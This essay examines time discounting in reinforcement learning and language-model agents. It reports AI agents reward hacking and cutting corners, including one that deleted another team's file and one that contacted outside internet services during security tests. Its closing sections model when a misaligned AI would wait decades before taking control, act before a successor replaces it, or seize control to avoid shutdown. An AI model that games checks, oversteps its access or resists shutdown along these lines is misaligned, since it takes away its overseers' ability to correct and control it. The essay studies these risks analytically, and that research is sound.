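A new agent trained at 10,000 steps a second with γ = 0.99 gives a reward 10 seconds away a weight with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point, so it has practically no chance of learning to wait for that reward. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, call such an agent "increasingly short-sighted" as the steps shrink.

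### What goes wrong when steps shrink

Adjusting γ fixes the short-sightedness, but shorter steps also cause a problem for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. In *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the differences between these estimates vanish as steps shrink, because the agent commits to an action for only one step.

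Suppose a robot earns one point a second and looks 10 seconds ahead, so its position is worth about 10 points. It loses one point for every second a wrong move lasts. At 10 steps a second, one wrong move loses 0.1 points, or 1% of the total. At 10,000 steps a second, it loses only 0.001%, which small errors in the estimates can easily hide.

Tallec and colleagues proved that, in the limit as the time step shrinks to zero, Q-learning's estimates carry no information about which action is better. They also tested DDPG, a relative of Q-learning, on five simulated control tasks, scaling the discount factor γ to keep the horizon fixed in clock time. With shorter steps, DDPG did worse on two tasks and became more erratic on a third. Their own method learns the value of the situation separately from each action's advantage per unit of time, which doesn't vanish as steps shrink. It worked well with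 shorter steps on three tasks, but the results on the other two were noisy or unclear.

An agent with very short steps can fail to work towards a later reward even if it isn't impatient. It may give the reward plenty of weight but be unable to tell which action leads to it.

Values of γ very close to 1 also slow learning. In the usual proof that Q-learning works, each round of updates multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Halving that error takes 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about 69,000 at γ = 0.99999. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) offers a method that avoids this problem, with guarantees that still hold as time steps get shorter, provided the world follows a sufficiently regular random process.

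Methods that adjust a policy directly have similar trouble. Park, Kim and Kim proved in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) that the noise in these methods' learning signal can grow without limit as time steps shrink. Shorter steps also hinder exploration, because an agent that picks a random direction at every step mostly cancels out its own movements. If its steps are a thousand times shorter, it gets only about a thirty-second as far in the same clock time. In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (2023), PPO, a popular method of this kind, failed to learn a robot benchmark at all when the step length changed but its settings stayed the same. Scaling the settings to the step length prevented the failures.

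Even with a suitable method, shorter time steps don't always help. Yao and colleagues show that shorter steps describe continuous time more accurately but make each observation noisier, so an agent with a fixed amount of data may learn a worse policy.

### Deciding less often

An agent can avoid many of these problems by holding each action for several steps. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) show in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* that repeating every action d times creates a new problem with a discount factor of γ^d per decision. If γ is 0.99 per frame of a video game and the agent decides every fourth frame, the factor per decision is about 0.96. The agent still discounts clock time at the same rate, but it has a quarter as many decisions to learn from. On some Atari games, agents learned best when they decided once every 180 frames, or three seconds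 of play.

Committing to an action is risky because something may happen before it ends. Park and colleagues let their agent repeat an action only until the agent's situation changes by more than a chosen amount. *TARC* (2025) describes a robot controller that chooses both an action and how long to hold it, and is penalized slightly for each new decision. A mind at k = 1,000 could likewise make decisions a thousand times as often as a person in an emergency and no more often than a person the rest of the time.

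When steps vary in length, a fixed γ per step discounts a long wait and a short one equally. The standard remedy is a semi-Markov model, which discounts by elapsed time. For example, *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) weights the reward from a decision made at time t by γ^t, regardless of how many decisions came before it.

Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, applies the same idea to agents that learn from irregular time steps, giving a step of length u a discount factor of e^(−ru). In one test, the steps ranged from a fifth of the normal length to three times the normal length. In another, the agent traded shares at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes and made a profit of about $21,000 on $100,000 in the third quarter of 2025, nearly twice as much as the next-best method. Algorithms designed for fixed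 steps did worse in both kinds of test. Nguyen's method also changes how the agent learns the values of its actions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from discounting by elapsed time.

In these algorithms, choosing a clock takes one line of code. If u is measured by an ordinary clock, the agent discounts by wall-clock time however fast it runs. If u is the amount of computing the agent did during the step, it discounts by something close to subjective time.

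### Learning how long to think

Most language-model agents train in environments that pause while they think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two video games, Frogger and Snake, that kept running while it reasoned. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments the model produces as it reasons. The game advanced after a set number of tokens, from 50 to 400, and a larger number corresponds to a faster mind. The table shows how often three kinds of agent won a version of Frogger that they hadn't trained on.

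| How the agent trained | 50 tokens per game update | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0% | 0.3% | 8% | 49% |
| With a fixed limit on thought per move | 24% | 27% | 28% | 97% |
| In a game that doesn't wait | 69% | 88% | 92% | 95% |

The agent in the first row is the same in every column, so its rise from 0% to 49% comes from speed alone. It never made a reasoning mistake in these tests and lost only when a car hit it while it was thinking. The agents with a fixed limit on thought always moved in time, but at the three lower speeds nearly three quarters of their games ended in a bad move.

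The agents in the last row learned when to think and when to move. They trained on a game that started slow and gradually sped up, and they could see it change while they were thinking. The scoring didn't reward finishing early, so they learned to hurry without any preference for earlier rewards. The games are simple, and Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model, but the result is consistent with the idea that haste depends on what the agent loses by delaying as well as on its discount rate.

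Training can also make an agent hasty by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a language model to write programs for data-science competitions. The model wrote one program per problem and earned a reward based on the program's score, with no discount for delay. But in one competition it settled on a crude method that ran in less than a second, although slower methods scored better.

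The cause was the training system, which learned from results as they came in. A one-second program can return a hundred results in the time a 100-second program takes to return one, so the quick method influenced the model far more often. Slow programs were also more likely to run out of time. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the effect of each result by the program's running time. The model then found slower and better methods, although its programs still tended to get faster during training.

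This bias depends on clock time, and faster hardware could make it worse. If an agent thought a thousand times faster but its laboratory tests took as long as before, a training system like this one might return up to a thousand times as many results from pure thought per test result as before. The agent could learn to avoid tests even if its designer had set γ to 1.

### An agent with a felt duration

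At least one agent estimates how long each step feels and discounts accordingly. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built a small agent that looks for food and avoids predators in a simulated world. One of its modules produces a number d, the "felt duration" of a step, from eight signals, including how much time has passed, how much the agent's internal state has changed, and how surprised it is. The discount factor for the step is then

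γ_eff = γ^(1 + 0.1(d − 1))

with γ = 0.99. An ordinary step has d = 1 and leaves γ unchanged. A step that feels twice as long has d = 2, which gives 0.99^1.1, or about 0.989, and shortens the horizon from 100 steps to 91. The agent therefore becomes slightly less patient when a lot is happening.

In the run that Xie examined closely, d stayed between 0.73 and 0.91, so γ_eff only varied between 0.99009 and 0.99027. Xie describes this as a shift of less than 0.03%, which understates the effect because the horizon depends on how far γ is from 1. Even so, the horizon only moved between about 101 and 103 steps.

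The felt-duration module didn't help the agent. Xie ran each version of the agent 20 times with different random seeds and measured how much food it ate per death. The agent averaged 0.75 with felt duration and two other self-monitoring modules, and 0.74 without any of them. In a harder world with changing predators and poisoned food, and after longer training, the agent scored 0.90 with the modules and 1.03 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Making the agent's decisions depend more directly on the other two modules raised the score to 1.08, but a slightly larger network with no modules scored 1.18.

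This is weak evidence against discounting by felt time, because the agent barely discounted that way. The factor of 0.1 in the formula removes most of the effect of d, and Xie never tested the felt-duration module separately from the other two. The design also keeps γ_eff between 0.9 and 0.999. If a step felt a thousand times as long as usual, the formula would give a discount factor of 0.36, but the lower limit would hold it at 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of 10 steps.

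### Learning without a discount factor

A designer can also leave out γ altogether and train the agent to earn the highest average reward over an endless future. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, trace this approach to an algorithm called R-learning. The agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward and judges each action by how much better it does than that. When actions vary in length, an action that takes time t and earns a reward B counts as

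B − Rt

plus the value of the situation it leads to, where R is the agent's average reward per unit of time. The agent thus charges itself for time at its usual rate of earning, much as an animal does in the reward-rate theories.

Suppose R is 2 points a second. An action that earns 10 points in one second counts as 8, and one that earns 30 points in 12 seconds counts as 6. If both lead to equally good situations, the agent prefers the quick one. If R were 1 point a second, the actions would count as 9 and 18, and the agent would prefer the slow one.

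If an agent runs at a constant speed, the reward it gives up by waiting is the same whether the reward rate R and the delay t are measured in clock time or experienced time. At k = 1,000 subjective seconds per clock second, 2 points per clock second is 0.002 points per subjective second, and 12 clock seconds are 12,000 subjective seconds, so the agent gives up 24 points either way. The two measures differ if the agent can change its speed. If it pauses for those 12 seconds, it still gives up 24 points by clock time but none by experienced time, so an agent that maximises reward per subjective second would have an incentive to pause during every slow stretch.

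An agent that strictly maximized long-run average reward would be extremely patient. A plan that yields nothing for a century and then 2 points a second forever has the same long-run average as one that yields 2 points a second from today. In practice, agents have to estimate R from limited experience, and errors in the estimate change how much they penalize waiting.

Shtossel and colleagues propose estimating R with a version of the harmonic mean, which gives the correct average speed for two journeys of equal length. The estimate can be badly wrong when the rewards are unequal. An agent that earns 1 point in one hour and 100 points in the next ten has earned 9.2 points an hour, but the harmonic mean of its two rates is 1.8. The agent would then underestimate the reward it loses by waiting.

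The average-reward approach has never been very popular. *EVAL* (2025) suggests this may be because it lacked successful algorithms, and according to *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), few still work with deep neural networks. Many researchers use a γ close to 1 instead. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) defends this by arguing that the best policy for a γ close enough to 1 also earns the best average reward. But *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) points out that most discounted algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1, and that how close γ has to be depends on features of the world that the designer doesn't know.

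### Whether the agent keeps its designer's γ

Designers often choose a γ below 1 to make learning easier, not to make the agent impatient. A γ below 1 keeps the sum of endless future rewards finite and limits how many earlier actions can share the credit for each reward. *EVAL* calls the choice of γ "unphysical" in the many problems where the real aim is to maximize total reward and discounting is only a proxy for it.

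*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that plays a video game, making a decision about every 0.13 seconds. Its γ of 0.9993 gives it a horizon of about three minutes, but a game can last tens of thousands of steps. A win 20,000 steps away has less than a millionth of its full weight, even though the designers wanted the agent to win. When they continued training with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, the agent won more often. They could change γ during training because it was a setting of the algorithm and reflected little of how much they themselves valued a later victory.

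After training, many agents no longer use the discount factor γ, because the policy network only takes in an observation and outputs an action. Training shaped the agent's choices only for the delays it encountered, so training with a 10-second horizon doesn't determine whether an agent would wait a month. It might generalise from its training and take whatever reward comes soonest, or it might have learned to pursue a goal such as winning, however long that takes. The agent that wrote quick programs without any discounting shows that haste can have other causes too.

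Still, γ affects behaviour. The Dota agent's win rate rose when its horizon grew, which suggests that the shorter horizon had limited its performance. An agent is unlikely to wait reliably for rewards that had almost no weight in its training.

The discount factor γ affects behavior much more directly in agents that plan while they run. Such an agent simulates possible futures, adds up the discounted rewards in each, and picks the best, so γ affects every choice. If faster hardware let it plan in steps a thousand times shorter and nobody adjusted γ, its horizon would shrink from 10 seconds to a hundredth of a second without any retraining.

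## How language models treat delays, elapsed time and budgets

Any tendency a language model has to discount delayed rewards comes from the human writing it learned from and from later training, in which the discount factor γ may play some part. Nobody sets the rate at which it should discount £100 due next year. Researchers have mostly tested for this tendency by offering models hypothetical sums of money.

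### Sooner and later money

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They fitted the usual hyperbolic discount curve to the answers. For people, the curve's steepness, κ, was about 0.013 per day, which means that money loses half its value to them when it is delayed by 11 weeks. By this measure, the models were considerably more patient. Their κ was three to eight times lower, so money lost half its value after a delay of roughly 8 to 20 months.

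The result is fragile, though. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, a version with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) leaned more towards immediate money, while one with eight billion leaned more towards later money. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a sum of about $25, $55 or $85 later and a smaller sum today. Someone who discounts consistently waits more often as the extra money for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern.

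*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, found more orderly results. It measured the delayed sum that a model would treat as equal to $1,000 now, at delays of one to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The main analysis left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve, which may be one reason the results look so orderly.

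Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic discount curve that large models give considerable weight to the future. That doesn't follow, because such a curve can fall very steeply. With a discount rate of κ = 1 per day, a reward due in 30 days is worth about 3% of the same reward today.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model tested was less patient than people. It fitted the same curve to choices about sums of up to $1,000 at delays from one month to 50 years. Newer models may be more patient, but the 2024 and 2026 studies also used different questions and delays, so their results don't establish a trend.

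Some answers may not reflect a preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 960 questions offering either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, but the model still picked the larger sum about half the time. Its choice on these questions depended on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. Of 29 other models, only those from leading companies, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, got at least 95% of these questions right. When the questions set no deadline, swapping the options did not change Qwen's preference, so a model can look consistent on one kind of question and arbitrary on another.

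### Whether the answers copy human text

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model chose between a sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The model took the earlier sum if it was at least 17 cents, but waited if it was 16 cents. This switch implies a discount rate of between 280% and 390% a year, close to the 345% that Thaler found for a delay of one month. When asked to explain itself, the model referred to how humans value rewards and mentioned hyperbolic discounting.

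This is a single conversation, and a model's account of its own choice is weak evidence about what produced it. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models show the hyperbola more, which also suggests copying if larger models reproduce human patterns more faithfully. If the hyperbola came from mistakes with hard sums, as Enke and colleagues found it often does in people, larger models should show it less, because they make fewer mistakes.

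Human writing about delay almost always refers to calendar days and years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen's internal activity arranges time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. They also made the model more patient by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to that activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4 without changing the model's speed or the rewards on offer.

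A language model moved to hardware a thousand times faster will give the same answer to a question about money in 30 days, apart from any randomness in how it picks its words. In that sense it discounts by clock time, but only because it can't tell from the question how fast it is running and never lives through the 30 days. A newly made emulation would soon learn how long a month had become, but a language model ordinarily starts each conversation with no memory of the last one.

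### Knowing how much time has passed

An agent can discount a wait by clock time only if it knows how long the wait is. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains why this is difficult for language models. A model might write 200 tokens of code in 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds over a network or 20 seconds on a home graphics card. The tokens are identical, so the model can't work out from its output how long the writing took. Models learn from their training data roughly how long people take over a task, but they can't use that to estimate their own speed.

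The same study compared models' predicted and actual completion times on 68 tasks, including debugging, summarising and creative writing. Predictions from GPT-5 and GPT-4o rose only weakly with the actual times. Those from the open models OLMo and Qwen clustered around arbitrary figures unrelated to the actual times.

Agents also misjudge the gaps between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests 18 models in conversations where the right action depends on how much time has passed since the last message. Suppose a user asks whether a train is late, then asks again. After ten seconds the agent can repeat its old answer, but after two hours it should check again. The models often relied on outdated information or ignored information that was still current.

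Timestamps should help with part of this. If the software around the agent puts the time on every message, the agent can subtract one timestamp from another to find how long a tool call or a pause lasted. It still has to judge whether the gap matters, since a two-hour-old train time may be useless while a two-hour-old postal address is fine. And because timestamps arrive only between messages, the agent can't use them to measure how long its current train of thought is taking. *ChronoState* (2026) gives the model the elapsed clock time as a separate number outside the text, which makes it possible to test whether a model can combine the age of a piece of information with its content.

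Some models write less as a countdown in the text runs down. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), models played a treasure hunt with no time limit and a game about a bomb set to explode. In the bomb game, the reasoning model QwQ wrote fewer tokens per step as the remaining time shrank. Llama also wrote less, but its output fell after the first step in every setting, so the countdown can explain only part of its drop.

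An agent that can't tell a one-second tool call from a one-hour one can't discount the hour more heavily. It can keep some track of its tokens, because it produces them and they stay in its context while it works. Tokens are also the nearest thing a language model has to subjective time, since they measure how much it has thought.

### Hurrying when tokens run short

A model's context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around the new Claude Sonnet 4.5. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition's researchers found the model made quicker decisions as it neared the end of its window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room left. The researchers called this "context anxiety" and noted that the model consistently underestimated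 how many tokens it had left.

This looks like haste driven by subjective time rather than clock time. At 50 tokens a second, a model fills a window of 200,000 tokens in a little over an hour. At a thousand times that speed, it takes four seconds. If the model hurries because it estimates that the window is nearly full, it will start hurrying at the same token at either speed.

But Cognition's remedy suggests that the cause was not pure time preference. The company enabled a context window of a million tokens but capped the model's use at 200,000. The model, apparently believing it had plenty of room, went back to working normally. Finishing a task properly still took as many tokens as before, so a model that disliked waiting through those tokens would have kept cutting corners. The change affected only how soon the model expected to run out. Before the change, Sonnet 4.5 had behaved like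 an emulated mind that expects to have little subjective time left.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, found the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and dealt with it differently. Summarising the earlier conversation so that the agent could carry on was not enough, so Anthropic had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with notes from the old one. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic's engineers ran the same system with the later Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer useful. Another of the company's engineering posts says, slightly more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" it. Haste of this kind can evidently disappear from one model to the next without anyone changing how fast the models run.

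Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models give up on a task because they think it is too long. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The easiest version took 7 moves and the hardest 4,095, and all fitted within the models' token limits. Other language models then read the reasoning for signs that a model had given up for this reason. Giving up this way accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

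After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, attempts that contained these worries were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. Among successful attempts, answers with these worries were 54% longer, whereas a simple tendency to finish early should have made them shorter.

Igbinedion and colleagues think the worry comes from bad estimates of token use. Models that expressed it overestimated their use by about 24%, and the others underestimated theirs by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates only after each attempt, so they can't show that a wrong forecast made the model give up.

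They also trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without such worries. With seven disks, the rate of worry fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3% to 7%. On a puzzle that involved finding the shortest path through a small grid, accuracy rose from 3% to 30%. Most of the gain on the grid puzzle probably came from training on correct solutions rather than from removing the worries, since a model trained on correct solutions with the worries left in reached 23%.

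Knowing about a limit doesn't always make an agent hasty. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see how many tool calls they had left chose different strategies for large and small budgets and got better results. Without that information, an agent searching the web used up its calls on brute-force searches and failed to answer the question. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five leading agents to predict, at each step of a task, a range for the resources they would still need. More capable agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness, so general progress in AI alone may not fix bad estimates.

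What an agent has reason to save also depends on what its budget counts. Under the instructions in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), every token of an agent's reasoning and code counts against its budget, but replies from the outside world don't. Waiting six hours for a tool call therefore uses no more of the budget than waiting one second. If training taught an agent to save tokens in this way, it might think sparingly and readily accept long physical waits, the opposite of a fast mind that thinks at length but won't wait for a test result.

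Tests of agents under pressure are harder to interpret. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools each made trip-planning agents break more of the user's requirements, although nobody had told them to hurry. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) does include urgent requests. For example, an agent might be asked to arrange an urgent arrival that is possible only by air, while under a strict rule against air travel. The agent should refuse, and if it books the flight, it has put the user's goal ahead of the rule. It may still have no preference of its own for an early result, because the urgency comes from the user.

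### Whether cheating shows impatience

Agents sometimes take shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task, a behavior called reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

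From outside, such an agent looks impatient, because it could have asked the other team and waited for a reply. But the way developers train agents can explain the behaviour without any discounting. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point whenever its work passes an automatic check, however long the work took. Let honest work pass with probability p_h and a shortcut with probability p_s, and let q be the chance that someone catches the shortcut and deducts L points. The shortcut earns more on average if

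p_s − qL > p_h

If a pass earns one point, honest work that passes 70% of the time earns 0.70 points on average, and a shortcut that passes 95% of the time but has a 5% chance of losing one point earns 0.90. The formula doesn't include delay, so training would favour the shortcut even if it took longer.

Discounting could still add a reason to cheat, but only if it were very steep. If discounting alone led an agent to take a shortcut that saved an hour but was worth 10% less than doing the job properly, its discount rate would have to be about 92,000% per calendar year. A mind that discounted at 3% per subjective year would have to run at roughly 30,000 times human speed, continuously for the whole hour, to be that impatient. The models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study had a κ below 0.005 per day, at which an hour's delay lowers the value of a reward by about 0.02%. Their answers about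 imaginary money may not predict what an agent does in the middle of a task, but they don't support the idea that agents cheat because they are impatient.

Some cheating agents are very persistent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that all five models in a set of its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible, but the model kept looking for a solution and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. An impatient agent would more likely have given up. The institute thinks how much models cheat depends largely on how developers train them.

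Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it believes will count as success. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told in the instructions that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Later, on a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen cheating succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Unlike a stable discount rate, a change in the expected reward from cheating would explain jumps like these.

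### Varying speed, delay and token budget separately

None of this rules out impatience as a contributing cause. Researchers could test for it by giving a coding agent two ways to check its work, a slow, thorough set of tests and one that finishes at once. The quick option has to be permitted, because otherwise an agent that never cheats would look patient however much it disliked waiting.

The researchers would make both options equally likely to earn the reward. They would also tell the agent that no other work is waiting and that nobody will cancel the task, because opportunity costs and hazards can look like discounting. They could then change three things independently:

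- the agent's speed, for example 50 or 500 tokens a second, by holding back the output of a fast model;
- the clock time that the thorough tests take, for example one minute or ten;
- the agent's token budget, for example 20,000 or 200,000, with a running count of what is left.

Most agents stop computing while a tool runs, like a paused em. Half of the agents should therefore have to keep computing by commenting on a log while the tests run. Over ten minutes, an agent at 50 tokens a second would write 30,000 tokens, and one at 500 would write 300,000. These tokens must not count against the budget or fill up the context window, or the agent might hurry to avoid running out.

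The table shows how often agents should choose the quick tests under each explanation.

| Cause of the haste | Thorough tests take longer | Faster agent, awake during the wait | Smaller token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing alone | no change | no change | no change if both options fit |
| Discounting by clock time | more often | little change | no change |
| Discounting by experienced time | more often if awake, no change if paused | more often | no change |
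| Fear of running out of tokens | no change | no change | more often |

Because agents can't sense their own speed, the researchers would have to state it and put timestamps on the messages. They could also tell some agents the wrong speed. If those agents followed the stated speed instead of the real one, they would be reasoning about a number in the text, much as they do when a question mentions 30 days. The researchers should also vary the order of the two options, because it strongly affected Qwen's answers about investments.

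If longer waits did push agents towards the quick tests, the researchers could raise the reward for the thorough ones until half the agents chose them again. They could then calculate a discount rate from the size of the increase. An agent that needed 10% extra to wait ten minutes would have a discount rate of about 500,000% a year, which the researchers could compare with the same model's choices about money.

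## Whether impatience would make fast AI more dangerous or less

Some people have hoped that impatience would make a powerful AI safer if its aims conflicted with ours, because an agent that won't wait ten minutes for a set of tests seems unlikely to spend decades plotting. Others expect such an AI to be dangerous because it would be very patient, or because it would have to act early however patient it was. These views make different assumptions about whether the AI discounts by experienced time or clock time, and about why it discounts.

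### Waiting for decades

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a very advanced AI with hostile aims might hold back at first. It could spend decades winning people's trust and making itself essential to power grids, finance and supply chains, until people could no longer resist it. It could wait that long because it might be "functionally immortal, experiencing time differently from humans".

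If a fast AI discounts by subjective time, its speed gives it a reason not to wait before trying to take control. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty calendar years last 30,000 subjective years. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking control today and a 95% chance after thirty years of growing human dependence. If it discounts at 3% per calendar year, waiting is worth 0.39 and acting now is worth 0.10, so it waits. At 3% per subjective year, waiting is worth practically nothing, and the AI would wait only if its rate were below 0.0075%.

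Yampolskiy's argument therefore holds only if the AI discounts by clock time, has almost no pure time preference, or can pause. The AI couldn't pause for the whole thirty years, because winning trust takes effort, but it could work in short bursts and pause in between.

An AI that doesn't age still faces other hazards. At the 0.1% risk of mental wear per subjective year assumed earlier, an AI at k = 1,000 has about one chance in ten trillion of keeping its aims intact for thirty calendar years, unless it can keep restoring a saved copy.

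People may also come to depend on AI without any AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that companies and states already have their own incentives to hand more work and influence to AI systems. An AI that had never planned beyond the next week could then have a 95% chance of taking control in year thirty. So an impatient AI might still make a late attempt, and people's growing dependence on AI would not be evidence that an AI was being patient.

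### Acting before a successor arrives

Even an AI with no pure time preference may have a strong reason not to wait long. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a self-preserving AI might face pressure to act against people if it knew a new version would replace it, even if it was unsure it would succeed.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an AI in this position. In its fictional scenario, in March 2028 a company has a model that secretly wants power, and in December the company deploys a much more capable successor. The first model sees that it has little chance of taking over, so it mostly does its job.

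If a company releases a new model every nine months, its current model faces a hazard rate of replacement of about 1.3 per calendar year. In the thirty-year example, the chance of success grows by an average of only 7.5% a year, so waiting that long makes no sense for an AI that expects to be obsolete within months. The AI's speed doesn't change this, because the hazard depends on the company's release schedule. If fast AIs also do the company's research, the next model may arrive even sooner.

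The AI could wait if its successors shared its goals, much as an em can leave its savings to a copy. But thirty years is enough time for forty models, and each would need about a 94% chance of sharing its predecessor's goals for waiting to be better than acting at once. Redwood Research doubts that an AI could rely on this. The AI's developers might train the next model differently, and if they failed to give the AI the goals they intended, the AI might also fail to give its own goals to its successor.

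Goldstein (2025) analyses conflict between humans and AI with a bargaining model of war, in which both sides would normally prefer a deal to a damaging fight. One reason deals fail is that a side that is gaining power can't credibly promise to honour them later, which gives the weakening side a reason to attack early. AI as a whole is gaining power relative to humanity, which gives it a reason to be patient, but any single model is losing power relative to its successors and so has a reason to act soon. Yampolskiy's argument therefore fits a lasting AI system better than it fits a model that its developers will soon retire.

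*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a reason for extreme haste. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that wants as much of it as possible would permanently lose access to some resources with each nanosecond of delay, so it might not even stop to fix a flaw in its own preferences. This loss depends on clock time, but it is tiny. The expansion takes billions of years, so waiting thirty years would lose only billionths of the total, which hardly matters if the wait makes success nine times as likely.

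### Whether shutdown is worth resisting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by taking control to avoid being shut down. The AI earns a reward of r per step, and at each step there is a chance p that people shut it down for good. It can instead give up one step's reward and pay a cost C to remove the danger permanently. With a discount factor of γ, its gain from taking control is

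γr/(1 − γ) − C − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If C is zero, this is positive whenever γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p). For a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the threshold is about 0.91. An AI with γ = 0.99 would give up as much as 49 steps' worth of reward to escape that risk. An AI with γ = 0.5 wouldn't take control even if C were zero and the chance of shutdown were 50% per step.

So in this model, patience makes an AI dangerous. But the model measures delay in steps, and a threshold of 0.91 means a discount rate of about 10% a year if a step lasts a year, or 3,500% if it lasts a day. To see what speed does, suppose people shut down such AIs at a rate of 2% per calendar year, and taking control requires one calendar year of physical work, during which the AI earns nothing but is safe from shutdown. The AI then gains by taking control only if its pure time preference is below about 14% per calendar year.

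An AI that discounts at 3% per subjective year would try to take control at human speed but not at five times human speed. If the year of work is all thinking, it takes less clock time as the AI speeds up, and the AI would keep trying until it ran at about 22 times human speed. Discounting by experienced time therefore makes a fast AI less likely to resist shutdown. An AI that discounts at 3% per clock year would resist at any speed.

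The two main causes of discounting have opposite effects on whether an AI would resist shutdown. An AI with a high pure time preference doesn't much mind losing next year's reward. An AI that faces a high risk of shutdown also expects little from next year, but it can improve its prospects by removing the risk. At a shutdown rate of 2% a year, the AI takes control if its pure time preference is below 14%, and at a rate of 50%, it does so if its preference is below about 60%. Either cause can make an AI prefer quick rewards, so that preference doesn't show whether it would resist shutdown.

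Saklakov assumes that taking control always succeeds and that waiting makes it no easier. The best policy is therefore to act at once or never, so the model doesn't cover Yampolskiy's AI, which acts later. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complicated if an AI became more capable over time.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

An AI with nothing to lose will try to take over even if it has only a 1% chance of success. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib says that an AI with no way to cooperate can only act uncooperatively. Some researchers therefore want to offer such AIs something in return for working honestly or revealing that their goals differ from their developers'.

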